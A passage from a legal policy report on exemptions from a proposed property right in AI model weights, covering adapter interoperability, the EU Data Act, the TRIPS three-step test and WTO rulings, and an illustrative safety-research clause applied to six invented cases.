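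*GRAFT* (Dinh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why an adapter trained for one model fails on another. The second model produces different activations from the same text, so the adapter receives inputs unlike those in its training and makes the wrong correction. Sometimes the adapter won't attach at all. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, which can't be applied directly to a smaller model distilled from it.

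Dinh and colleagues moved adapters from Qwen2.5, a language model, to Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that also handles images. They ran the same text through both and recorded the activations reaching each layer. They then fitted a matrix T that translates the new model's activations, X<sub>new</sub>, into approximately those of the old one:

X<sub>new</sub>T ≈ X<sub>old</sub>

Replacing A with AT<sup>⊤</sup> builds this translation into the adapter. The same T works for every adapter moved between these two models, so the old model is needed only once. But fitting T requires white-box access to both models, which a right in weights would restrict.

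That doesn't make copying the old model necessary. Dinh and colleagues still trained each adapter on the new model, using data for the new task. Starting from the old adapter worked better on most tasks than starting from random numbers, but it wasn't required. If the hospital has kept its discharge letters, it can train a new adapter without using the old model's weights.

An exemption would matter more to a company that has lost its training data. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) points out that retraining is often infeasible because the data is unavailable or the computing cost is too high, and reports moving adapters between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models without data or further training. However, a court might not accept high cost alone as proof that copying was indispensable.

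Adapters that work across models could reduce the need for an exemption. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) proposes adapters that read patterns in how models relate words to each other, because these patterns are similar across models. An outsider could train such an adapter on an open model, and the owner of a closed model could attach it without sharing the weights.

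Article 6 would be a poor template even where copying is necessary. Accolade was looking for a short piece of code and a few rules, which it could write down and separate from the games. An adapter depends on how the whole model responds and may attach to almost every layer. A rule that lets people copy only "the necessary parts" would therefore either forbid the work or allow them to copy everything. The statute should expressly permit people to run the model to develop an adapter.

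Few developers would need an interoperability exemption to build adapters for Llama, because Meta's licence already covers most of them. The exemption would mainly help people whose licence has ended or who never had one.

### Switching costs and independent monitors

Switching costs are a good argument for letting customers move adapters between models, because customers who leave a model lose the money they put into it. The hospital may have paid for a dozen adapters, and its supplier may stop supporting the model they depend on. If it can move the adapters cheaply, it can choose a safer or cheaper replacement. However, customers who have a licence and their own data can already move their adapters.

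Independent monitoring is a better reason for an exemption. Suppose a company sells hospitals a probe that reads Llama's activations and warns when the model is probably inventing facts. The company has to run Llama to train the probe, and must do so again whenever Meta releases a new version. A research exemption might cover the original study but not the commercial product, just as the exemption in Proveris did not cover a device for testing nasal sprays. Meta could then refuse a licence to a company whose monitor made Llama look unreliable.

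An interoperability clause would fill that gap by letting the company develop, sell and maintain the probe, and letting hospitals attach it to models they may already use. A monitor for ChatGPT would still require a legal duty to provide access to the model.

### Objections to an exemption

The main objection to an interoperability exemption is that the market already works without one. Companies openly imitate OpenAI's interface, and software developers switch between models every day. An exemption could also cast doubt on these practices, as the Register of Copyrights warned about section 1201. A statute should instead provide that calling an interface, reading a file format or using a protocol does not infringe the right.

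A more serious worry is that companies could use an exemption to clone models. Customers adapt to how a model responds as well as to its interface. Instructions that produce a neat table from Claude may produce a disorganized answer from Gemini, so the most convenient replacement for Claude would answer exactly as Claude does. The obvious way to build that replacement is to train it on Claude's answers. MiniMax could call this compatibility and cite Connectix, which also built a substitute for the product it had studied.

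The comparison with Connectix fails because Connectix wrote its own code, whereas a distilled model gets much of its ability from the original model's answers. But Article 6's ban on programs "substantially similar" in expression might not stop MiniMax, since its model's weights could be completely different from the original's. An interoperability clause therefore needs the same ban on training substitute models that the research exemption has. It should also define interoperability as exchanging and using information, so that imitating another model's answers doesn't qualify.

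### Switching under the EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires providers of "data processing services", such as cloud companies, to remove obstacles to switching. Gauci (2026) argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that a metered model API sold to businesses probably counts as such a service, because the customer is in substance buying computing power. An ordinary consumer chatbot probably doesn't, because its user is paying for answers.

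If Gauci is right, the Data Act's text on EUR-Lex would require a company like OpenAI to provide open interfaces free of charge to its customers and to the suppliers they are moving to. From 12 January 2027, it could not charge customers for switching. The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act versione 1.4 22 gennaio 2026* (2026), a non-binding guide, says customers can take their input and output data with them. But the duty to help customers achieve equivalent performance elsewhere applies only to basic infrastructure, such as rented servers, and the Act does not give anyone access to model weights.

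The Act probably doesn't entitle a customer to train a replacement on the answers she exports. She might argue that it does, because it also forbids contractual obstacles to switching. But according to the recitals in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, a provider need not rebuild its service on a competitor's systems, so it seems unlikely that the customer has a right to rebuild it from the answers.

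The rules may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a position on simplifying EU data law. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) reports that proposals under discussion in June would have relaxed the switching rules for some older contracts, mainly those for custom-made services or with smaller providers. Industry groups did not expect the European Parliament to settle its position before early 2027.

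It is unclear whether a customer who pays OpenAI to fine-tune a model could demand the resulting adapter. The customer supplied the training data, but the Act does not require a provider to hand over digital assets that are trade secrets or are protected by intellectual property rights. OpenAI would have a reason to refuse, because the size of a LoRA adapter's matrices can reveal the model's width, which OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues to withhold for GPT-3.5.

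A new right in weights could make a customer's position worse. If the right covered adapters and belonged to the model's owner, OpenAI could refuse to hand over a customer's adapter on intellectual property grounds, even when the adapter revealed nothing secret. The statute should therefore say that the owner's right in a model does not extend to adapters that customers train, or pay the owner to train, on their own data.

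## The three-step test in international treaties

An exemption from a new right in model weights would probably not have to satisfy any existing treaty. An exemption that also covered copyright or patents would have to, because treaties limit the exceptions countries can make to those rights. Lawyers call this limit the three-step test. Panels of the World Trade Organization (WTO) explained the test in two rulings in 2000. A carefully drafted exemption for safety research would have a good chance of passing it.

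### The wording

The test dates from 1967, when governments revised the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty. The revised Convention recognised a general right to control copying for the first time, and negotiators put a formula for exceptions to that right in Article 9(2). Later negotiators adapted the formula for Articles 13, 26(2) and 30 of the WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (2017), usually called TRIPS, which binds WTO members.

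| | Berne 9(2) | TRIPS 13 | TRIPS 26(2) and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights covered | Copying of literary and artistic works | All exclusive rights in copyright | Industrial designs (26(2)) and patents (30) |
| Scope | "certain special cases" | "certain special cases" | "limited exceptions" |
| Normal exploitation | No conflict | No conflict | No unreasonable conflict |
| Legitimate interests | No unreasonable prejudice to the author | No unreasonable prejudice to the right holder | No unreasonable prejudice to the owner, "taking account of the legitimate interests of third parties" |

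An exception must meet all three conditions, and the country defending it must prove that it does. The patent and design versions of the test are less strict. They allow a reasonable conflict with the owner's normal exploitation of the patent or design, and they expressly take account of the interests of other people, who in the case of AI could include the users of a dangerous model.

A committee at the 1967 conference illustrated the test with photocopying. Making a very large number of copies might conflict with normal exploitation, in which case it could not be allowed. Making a rather large number for industrial companies might be acceptable if they paid. A small number could be made without payment, particularly "for individual or scientific use". A university team copying Llama looks like the small-number case, while copying by a whole industry of commercial auditors looks more like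 the case in which companies should pay.

### Whether the test applies to weights

If weights count as computer programs or original compilations, TRIPS requires countries to protect them by copyright, and any exception must satisfy Article 13. Whether weights fit either category is doubtful, as discussed in earlier sections, and TRIPS itself excludes "mathematical concepts as such" from copyright. Article 30 applies if weights form part of a patented invention. Article 26(2) hardly matters here, because design rights protect a product's appearance.

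A sui generis right like the one Liao proposes would fall outside all these articles. TRIPS defines intellectual property as the categories it lists, from copyright to trade secrets, and a right in learned numbers is not among them. The country creating the right could therefore attach any research exemption it liked. But if it wrote that research infringed "no intellectual property right", the exemption would also limit copyright and patents, and the country would have to defend those limits under the three-step test.

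A statute can impose the three-step test even when no treaty requires it. Article 8(2) of the EU's Database Directive forbids lawful users from doing anything that conflicts with normal exploitation of a database or unreasonably prejudices its maker's legitimate interests. EU copyright law also applies the test to its own exceptions, including the one for text mining. A test in domestic law is worse for a researcher than a treaty obligation because an AI company could use it to sue her, whereas only governments can bring WTO disputes. She would then have to predict how a judge would assess the market for the company's model. A drafter creating a new right should leave the test out of the statute and check that no trade agreement extends it to the new right.

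Trade secrets have no three-step test. Article 39 of TRIPS requires countries to let companies stop others from acquiring, using or disclosing their secrets "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". That phrase covers at least breach of contract and breach of confidence, but the article doesn't mention reverse engineering. A country could therefore let a researcher work out the weights in a phone app she had bought. It would have a weaker legal case for letting METR publish transcripts that METR had promised to keep confidential. That is another reason for a law to uphold confidentiality terms that a researcher accepted in return for special access.

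The US distillation bills create no intellectual property right, so Congress could exempt researchers from them without considering the test.

### The treaty on chip layouts

TRIPS treats chip layouts differently. Article 35 incorporates most of a 1989 treaty on them, which never came into force on its own. Article 6(2)(a) of that treaty bars countries from outlawing the copying of a layout for private purposes, or solely for evaluation, analysis, research or teaching. Article 6(2)(b) lets the person who did the analysis use what she learned in her own original layout, much as section 906 does in the United States.

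The three-step test allows countries to make exceptions but doesn't require them to, whereas the chip treaty's research clause is compulsory. A WTO member that made it illegal to copy a chip's layout in order to evaluate it would violate TRIPS.

The clause covers only chips, so it doesn't protect anyone who copies weights. It is still a useful precedent, because governments built the research exception into a new right from the start. If they ever negotiate a treaty on model weights, this wording would be much better for researchers than the three-step test. Like Liao's exception, it covers evaluation as well as research.

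### Drug tests and stockpiles in Canada

Canadian patent law had two exceptions that helped makers of generic drugs. One was a regulatory-testing exemption much like the American one. The other let them manufacture and store a patented drug during the last six months of the patent, so they could sell it as soon as the patent expired. The European Communities, as the EU was known at the WTO, challenged both. *Canada* (2000), the WTO panel's report, upheld the testing exception but not the stockpiling exception.

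The panel read "limited exceptions" as those that make only a small reduction in the owner's legal rights, whatever their economic effect. Stockpiling failed this condition because the law put no cap on quantities, so for six months owners completely lost the right to stop rivals from making the drug. Canada replied that owners still had the exclusive right to sell to consumers, but the panel refused to treat that right as more important than the others.

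Regulatory tests can also require companies to make a lot of a drug, but the panel accepted this because they made it only to satisfy a regulator. Canada also assured the panel that companies could not sell their test batches, even after the patent expired.

The panel then considered normal exploitation of the patent. A generic company needs three to six and a half years to develop its version and get it approved. Without the testing exception, the owner could keep the market to itself for much of that time after the patent expired. The panel thought a short advantage after expiry was normal, since rivals need time to build up stock. But it considered the much longer delay an accidental result of combining patent law with drug regulation, and most patent owners get no such benefit.

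Finally, the European Communities argued that drug companies had a legitimate interest in the delay. They too lose years waiting for approval, which leaves them only eight to 12 years of a 20-year patent in which to sell the drug. The panel held that an interest is legitimate only if public policy or other social norms support it. Governments disagreed about whether to compensate drug companies for the lost time, and the panel declined to settle that political dispute.

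The panel used scientific experiments to illustrate what a legitimate interest is. People often argue that both scientists and the public have a legitimate interest in using published patents to advance knowledge. The panel adopted this reasoning, which is encouraging for researchers, but it expressly did not decide whether national exceptions for experiments comply with Article 30.

### Music in American restaurants

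A 1998 amendment to US copyright law let many restaurants, bars and shops play music from the radio or television without paying songwriters, as the USTR's *Section 110(5) of US Copyright Act* explains. This "business exemption" covered restaurants and bars smaller than 3,750 square feet and shops smaller than 2,000, as well as larger premises with limited equipment. A WTO panel ruled against it in June 2000.

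The exemption was well defined because its size limits were clear. But it was not a "special case", because about 70% of restaurants, 73% of bars and 45% of shops were small enough to qualify. The panel counted every business that could use the exemption, including those that didn't currently play music. It also decided that an exception doesn't need a legitimate public purpose to pass this step, which means that an exemption that is too broad will fail this step even if it has a good purpose, such as safety.

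The panel held that an exempted use conflicts with normal exploitation if it competes with the ways owners normally make money from the right and costs them "significant or tangible commercial gains". This includes income likely to become important in future. The United States pointed out that music-licensing organisations had licensed fewer than a fifth of restaurants. The panel was not persuaded, since owners may fail to collect money simply because their rights are hard to enforce. But it also rejected the European argument that every use with an economic benefit for the user is part of normal exploitation, under which hardly any exception could pass.

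The panel upheld an older exemption for businesses using an ordinary home radio or television. By then it applied only to works such as operas and musicals, and the panel had no evidence that copyright owners normally charged restaurants and shops for playing broadcasts of them.

After losing its case, Canada promised to implement the ruling on stockpiling in full (Raghavan, *Panel Narrows Public Policy Options*, 2000). The United States, which also lost, was still filing status reports on the music ruling 21 years later (WTO, *United States*, 2021). A country that loses a WTO case can face trade retaliation, but the ruling doesn't cancel its exemption. Researchers could keep relying on the exemption until the legislature changed it.

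### How a safety exemption would fare

#### Scope

An exemption for testing a model and publishing the results can be open to anyone who behaves responsibly and still be narrow in what it permits, even if thousands of people qualify. Canada's testing exception was open to "any person", and it passed the test because of what people could do under it. The music panel did count potential users, but it accepted that a law can define a special case by factors other than who benefits. An exemption that also covered research done with the model would be much harder to defend.

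Interpretability researchers usually have to copy a whole model. The Canadian ruling suggests that this doesn't by itself rule out an exemption, since drug companies could make entire batches of a patented drug as long as they used them only for tests. A distiller might build a competing model under the exemption and hold it back until it can be sold, which is closer to stockpiling.

#### Paid access for evaluators

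An AI company could argue that evaluation is a separate market. It might plan to sell testing licences, as songwriters sell licences to restaurants, and say that a free exemption would destroy that business.

Evaluators such as METR now often get free access, and some testers earn bounties. But under the music panel's reasoning, current practice doesn't settle the question. If more laws require audits, access for evaluators could become valuable, and a company could plausibly claim that it would normally expect to earn income from it.

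The company's argument is much weaker if the exemption removes only the need for permission. OpenAI charges for queries to its models, and a researcher would still pay the usual price under a law that stopped OpenAI from forbidding the test. Meta lets people download Llama for free, so a research copy doesn't replace a sale. The conflict is more serious when someone recovers a closed model's weights and runs them to avoid paying for the API. Limiting the exemption to research on the model would bar that person from using the copy for other work.

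The remaining issue is the fee for permission itself. Under the patent version of the test, a country could argue that charging people for permission to look for faults is not essential to the goals of patent law, a criterion the Canadian panel considered among other things. The argument is less secure under copyright, because the music panel gave more weight to markets that might become important and an exception fails if it conflicts at all with normal exploitation. Neither panel considered a market in permission to test a product, so a drafter can't be certain how either version would treat the fee.

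#### Harm to the owner

The music panel described unreasonable prejudice as an unreasonable loss of income, so a company might try to count sales it lost after an embarrassing study. But the panel also said that legitimate interests are those justifiable in light of the reasons for granting exclusive rights. Copyright and patents exist to reward people for creating things, so an interest in hiding defects is hard to justify on that basis.

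The risk of leaks is a stronger objection. If a careless laboratory let a competitor obtain secret weights, the owner would suffer the kind of loss that an exclusive right should prevent. A country could answer that its exemption requires laboratories to meet security conditions, but it would have little defense if the exemption had no such conditions.

### The strict and balanced readings

Both panels treated the steps as separate requirements, so an exception that fails one step fails the whole test. The music panel added that Article 13 could have only a "narrow or limited operation". On this strict reading, a safety exemption that took significant income from owners would be unlawful under copyright, however many people it protected. Paying the owners would not change this, because the 1967 committee considered payment relevant only if an exception did not conflict with normal exploitation.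 The legal scholar Dinwoodie observed that WTO panels' interpretations may change how much freedom countries have over their own copyright law.

In a 2008 declaration from a project at the Max Planck Institute in Munich, a group of copyright scholars proposed a more balanced reading of the test. They argued that courts should assess the three steps together and should not automatically read exceptions narrowly. In their view, an open-ended exception could be a "special case" if people could reasonably foresee its scope. Important competing considerations could justify an exception at the normal-exploitation step, particularly if owners received adequate compensation. They also wanted courts to consider human rights, competition and the public interest in scientific progress.

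The declaration would make a safety exemption much easier to defend, because a country could weigh the value of finding dangerous flaws against the income owners might have earned from testing licences, instead of having to prove that the exemption didn't conflict with a normal market.

The declaration has some historical support. A study for WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, quotes a Swiss delegate to the Berne negotiations of 1884, who said that the public interest rightly sets "limits to absolute protection". Governments also agreed in 1996 that countries could devise new copyright exceptions suited to "the digital network environment". The wording of TRIPS is less helpful, because the patent article mentions third parties and tolerates reasonable conflicts, while the copyright article does neither. This suggests that the negotiators allowed more balancing when they wanted to.

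The declaration is a scholarly proposal about copyright and doesn't bind anyone. WTO panels don't have to follow earlier panels either, but they usually take adopted reports seriously. A drafter should therefore write the exemption to pass the test under the strict reading and keep the balanced reading as a fallback argument.

### Drafting features that reduce the risk

| Feature | How it helps |
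|---|---|
| A list of permitted acts, limited to research on AI models | Shows that the exemption is clearly defined and narrow |
| A ban on deploying or selling substitute models | Does the same job as Canada's assurance that companies could not sell test batches |
| Normal charges for queries and computing | Leave the owner's main source of income alone |
| Security rules for unpublished weights | Reduce the risk of serious harm to the owner |
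| Separate clauses for copyright, patents and the new right | Keep a problem with one clause from affecting the others |

A patent exception written only for AI would be open to challenge, because Article 27.1 of TRIPS forbids discrimination between fields of technology and the Canadian panel held that this rule applies to exceptions too. It is safer to exempt experiments on any patented invention, as many European countries do, although the panel said that countries may make genuine exceptions for problems that arise only in certain product areas. Canada's law satisfied the rule partly because it covered every product that needed regulatory approval, even though the public debate had been entirely about drugs.

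Because the country has to prove its case, the legislature should also publish its evidence when it passes the exemption. It should estimate how many people could use the exemption, what owners currently earn from evaluators, and how much of that income they would keep. The United States had a clear rule about floor space, but could offer only a historical explanation when the music panel asked why restaurants should pay for CDs and not for the radio.

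## A draft exemption applied to six cases

Several organisations have published template clauses to protect AI or security researchers. Most deal with hacking laws, digital locks on copyrighted works or companies' own policies, so a drafter working on a right in model weights can reuse some of their wording but not a whole clause.

### Published model clauses

The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) contains the text of a proposed section 1201 exemption for AI research, which the Copyright Office refused later that year. The exemption would have covered good-faith testing for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs". Like the existing exemption for security research, it would have required the owner's or operator's authorisation to test a hosted system, so it probably would not have covered someone who jailbroke ChatGPT without OpenAI's permission.

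Rapid7's *Proposed security researcher protection for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)* (2021) would give security researchers a defence against some civil claims. They would have to collect only the information they needed, report a flaw to the computer's owner or a federal cybersecurity agency before telling anyone else, and wait a reasonable time before publishing. The defence would also cover tests that found nothing. But researchers couldn't publish a trade secret without its owner's permission, which would seriously restrict research into secret weights.

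Companies can adopt disclose.io's *Safe Harbor*, a free clause that authorises testing and waives any terms of service that would interfere with it. Many companies promise less. disclose.io's *Level 3 — Partial Safe Harbor* explains that a promise not to take legal action makes it safe to report a flaw, but not necessarily to look for one. *Level 4 — Full Safe Harbor* describes policies that expressly call the testing lawful.

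Voluntary clauses also depend on companies wanting them. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to add an exception for researchers and journalists to its terms. Facebook considered this for months, then refused, claiming it couldn't tell good-faith from bad-faith uses of the same tools. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that several AI companies said they would not change their policies until the government required them to. The memo asks Congress to extend a proposed safe harbour for social-media research to generative AI, but its draft text covers only a Defense Department programme that rewards people for finding flaws.

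disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found no safe harbour for security research in any of the ten bills it reviewed. It proposes adding a sentence to each, stating that nothing in the act requires a developer to restrict, refuse or monitor the use of its model for good-faith security research on systems the user is authorised to test. A company's lawyers could cite that sentence if an auditor asked why the company allowed such requests. The company could still refuse them.

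### An illustrative clause

The clause below was written for this report, and no legislature or organisation has proposed it. It is meant for a law that creates an exclusive right in weights and restricts training on model outputs.

> **Research exemption**
>
> (1) A person does not violate this Act by querying, copying, keeping, sharing, running or modifying a model, recovering its weights, training on its outputs or activations, or publishing findings, in order to study, test or evaluate that model or AI models generally, build tools that detect harmful outputs, or reproduce published research ("permitted work").
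>
> (2) This section protects anyone, paid or unpaid, including those who host or assist the work.
>
> (3) The person must not:
>
> (a) take part in stealing weights or run a network of fraudulent accounts;
>
> (b) without the owner's permission, sell, deploy or publicly release the model, or a substitute derived from its weights or outputs;
>
> (c) if the owner never published the weights, share them outside the project, leave them unsecured, or recover more of them than the test needs; or
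>
> (d) reveal how to exploit a serious flaw, except to a regulator, until 90 days after reporting the flaw to the owner.
>
> (4) A contract term that forbids permitted work on any model is void, unless it is a reasonable duty of confidence accepted in return for access that ordinary customers lack. An owner may not close an account because of permitted work.
>
> (5) Once the person produces records of the work, anyone alleging a breach of subsection (3) must prove the breach. An owner who threatens or brings a claim, knowing that this section bars it, must pay the person's costs and losses.
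>
> (6) This section does not make other conduct unlawful.

| Choice | Reason |
|---|---|
| A list of acts | A researcher who may inspect a model but not run it, modify it or publish the results can do very little. |
| "study, test or evaluate" | A court might not regard a routine safety audit as research. |
| "AI models generally" | A student may use Llama to learn how language models work without caring about Llama itself. |
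| "tools that detect harmful outputs" | These words let the Montreal laboratory train its classifier. |
| "reproduce published research" | Many published studies used a model as a tool and did not study the model. |
| Protection for anyone | A self-taught tester can be as careful as a professor, and both may need a cloud company to host the weights. |
| No theft or networks of fraudulent accounts | This excludes organised distillers but not someone who opens a new account after a ban. |
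| No substitute model | A competitor can learn from the research but can't turn it into a rival product. |
| Limits on unpublished weights | A leak could cause harm that nobody can reverse. |
| A 90-day wait | The owner gets time to fix a flaw but can't block publication indefinitely. |
| Void contract terms | Otherwise an owner could cancel the exemption in its terms of service. |
| A "reasonable" duty of confidence | Owners can still share secrets with evaluators, but a court could refuse to let them hide evidence of danger. |
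| No retaliation against accounts | A researcher who loses her account can't check whether the owner fixed the flaw. |
| Records first, then proof by the accuser | A researcher can show what she did but can't prove that she never did anything else. |
| Payment for bad-faith threats | Felten's team withdrew its paper after a letter, so a penalty only for lawsuits would be too late. |
| Subsection (6) | An owner could otherwise argue that anything the exemption leaves out must be illegal. |

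### The six cases

All six cases are invented.

| Case | Result | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| An interpretability team uses licensed weights | Exempt | "study"; "a contract term forbidding permitted work is void" |
| The same team uses leaked weights | Exempt from this Act, but not from trade-secret law | "take part in stealing"; "never published" |
| A security firm recovers part of a model through its API and reports the leak | Exempt | "recovering its weights"; "than the test needs" |
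| A start-up trains a rival model and calls it safety research | Not exempt if it sells, deploys or releases the model | "a substitute derived from its weights or outputs" |
| An academic keeps a retired model to reproduce a paper | Exempt if she has a copy that the owner once published | "keeping"; "reproduce published research" |
| A tester publishes results despite a ban on benchmarking | Exempt | "publishing findings"; "a contract term forbidding permitted work is void" |

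**Licensed weights.** A university team downloads an open-weight model under a licence that allows ordinary use but forbids studying the model's internals. The team records activations and trains small probes on them. Subsection (1) covers both acts, and subsection (4) cancels the licence's ban. If the owner had instead given the team secret weights under a confidentiality agreement, the team could still run its experiments but would have to keep any reasonable promise about what it could publish.

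**Leaked weights.** Suppose the team instead finds a closed model's weights on a file-sharing site. The team didn't take part in the theft, so it may study the weights if it secures its copy and doesn't share it. These duties apply even though other copies are circulating, because the owner never published the weights.

The team could still face a trade-secret claim. US law can make people liable for acquiring a secret they know someone else obtained improperly, and the clause exempts them only from "this Act". A legislature has limited room to waive such claims, because TRIPS also requires protection against third parties who knew that a secret came from a breach of confidence. The owner's case would be weaker if the weights had spread so widely that they were no longer secret, but a cautious university would probably refuse the project anyway.

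The Hacking Policy Council text requires the researcher to have lawfully acquired the device, not the copy of the program. Oddly, a team running stolen weights on a computer it had bought might meet that condition. A drafter should make the exemption depend on how the person got the weights.

**A partial recovery.** A security firm discovers that an API returns enough information to work out a model's last layer. It recovers the layer, tells the owner, waits 90 days and publishes the method without the weights. The firm hopes the publicity will bring in customers, but the exemption covers paid work, so this doesn't disqualify it. However, if recovering a few rows would have proved the leak, recovering the whole layer might have been more than the test needed.

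The Hacking Policy Council's list of purposes might not cover this test, because a leak of weights isn't bias, discrimination or infringement, and probably isn't a harmful output. A U.S. Senate (2026) bill on testing frontier models is more suitable because it lists "model theft or extraction attacks" among the ways someone could exploit a flaw in an AI system.

**A rival model.** A start-up collects two million answers from a competitor's coding model and trains its own model on them. It publishes a short paper on the competitor's mistakes, then sells access to its model. The paper might satisfy subsection (1), but selling a substitute breaches subsection (3)(b). The start-up therefore loses the exemption for the training as well as the sales.

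If the start-up had published only its scores and kept the model private, it would have remained exempt. The ban would also cover a second model trained on the first model's answers, but the owner would have to prove the link, which could be difficult if the start-up's training records were incomplete or false.

**A retired model.** An academic downloaded a model for a medical study. Its owner later withdrew it and told users to delete their copies. She may keep hers and rerun the study, even though she is using the model as a tool. She may also give a copy to another team that wants to check her results, because the owner once published the weights. She may not post the model for anyone to download. The clause is therefore narrower than people running a permanent public archive would like, but without this limit anyone could republish a commercial model and call the website an archive.

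The clause would not help her if she had used the model only through an API, because the ban on closing accounts doesn't require an owner to keep a model available.

**A ban on benchmarking.** A tester compares three models' answers to medical questions and publishes the scores, although one company's terms forbid benchmarking. The company can't enforce the ban or close her account over the study. If it knows the exemption applies and still sends her a threatening letter, it must pay her legal costs. The scores don't reveal how to exploit a flaw, so she doesn't have to wait 90 days before publishing them.

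The case would be harder if she had joined a private preview and promised to keep its results confidential. A preview open to every customer would not count as special access. The Hacking Policy Council's exemption would not have helped her in either situation because it would leave terms of service unchanged, as the council acknowledges in its letter.

### Stricter and looser versions

Small wording changes would alter the result for the security firm. If the clause covered only work done "solely" for research, the owner could argue that the firm also wanted customers. Rapid7 used "solely" to exclude people who sell vulnerabilities or bet on a company's share price falling. That aim is reasonable, but a drafter can forbid those activities directly without making the firm's other motives relevant. Adding Rapid7's ban on publishing trade secrets might let the owner stop the firm from revealing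 the model's width, even after the owner had fixed the leak.

A looser clause could remove the limit on how much of a model the firm may recover. The firm could then extract the entire model if it found a way, although it would seldom need a complete copy to prove a leak. It would still have to store the copy securely.

In the start-up's case, a stricter clause could forbid releasing any model trained on another model's outputs. The start-up would still lose, but so would the Montreal laboratory, which could no longer release its classifier.

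If the exemption replaced the ban on substitutes with a requirement that the work be "primarily" for research, the start-up could cite its paper as a defence. Forbidding only sales would also be too loose, because the start-up could give the model away and earn money by running it for customers.

### A checklist for research clauses

Some bills contain language that could be mistaken for protection of independent researchers. According to disclose.io's review, several state bills apply the term "good faith" to developers' statements or employees' whistleblowing, but none of those provisions covers independent testing. Also according to the review, New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited universities doing academic AI research from developers' duties but has no equivalent exemption for independent researchers.

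| Drafting failure | Sign in the text |
|---|---|
| It protects only people who already have permission | "authorised", "in compliance with the terms" or "with the authorization of the owner" |
| It refers to an exception that doesn't exist | "permitted exception" with no definition, as in the 2026 US distillation bills |
| It protects developers instead of outside researchers | "Evaluating the model" appears only in an exclusion from developers' duties |
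| It excludes independent testers | "accredited", "non-profit" or "research organisation" |
| It covers too few acts | It mentions reverse engineering or inspection, but not running, modifying, training or publishing |
| It makes mixed motives risky | "solely" |
| It lets the owner judge the researcher | "at our sole discretion", or no mention of who decides |
| It removes the wrong obstacle | It exempts researchers from one law but doesn't mention contracts or account closures |
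| It gives researchers no right they can enforce | "does not create a right", or a promise that prosecutors "should" decline a case |
| It gives copiers a defence | It requires a research purpose but sets no limit on releasing or deploying substitute models |
| It leaves owners free to make empty threats | It has no penalty for a claim that the owner knows is baseless |
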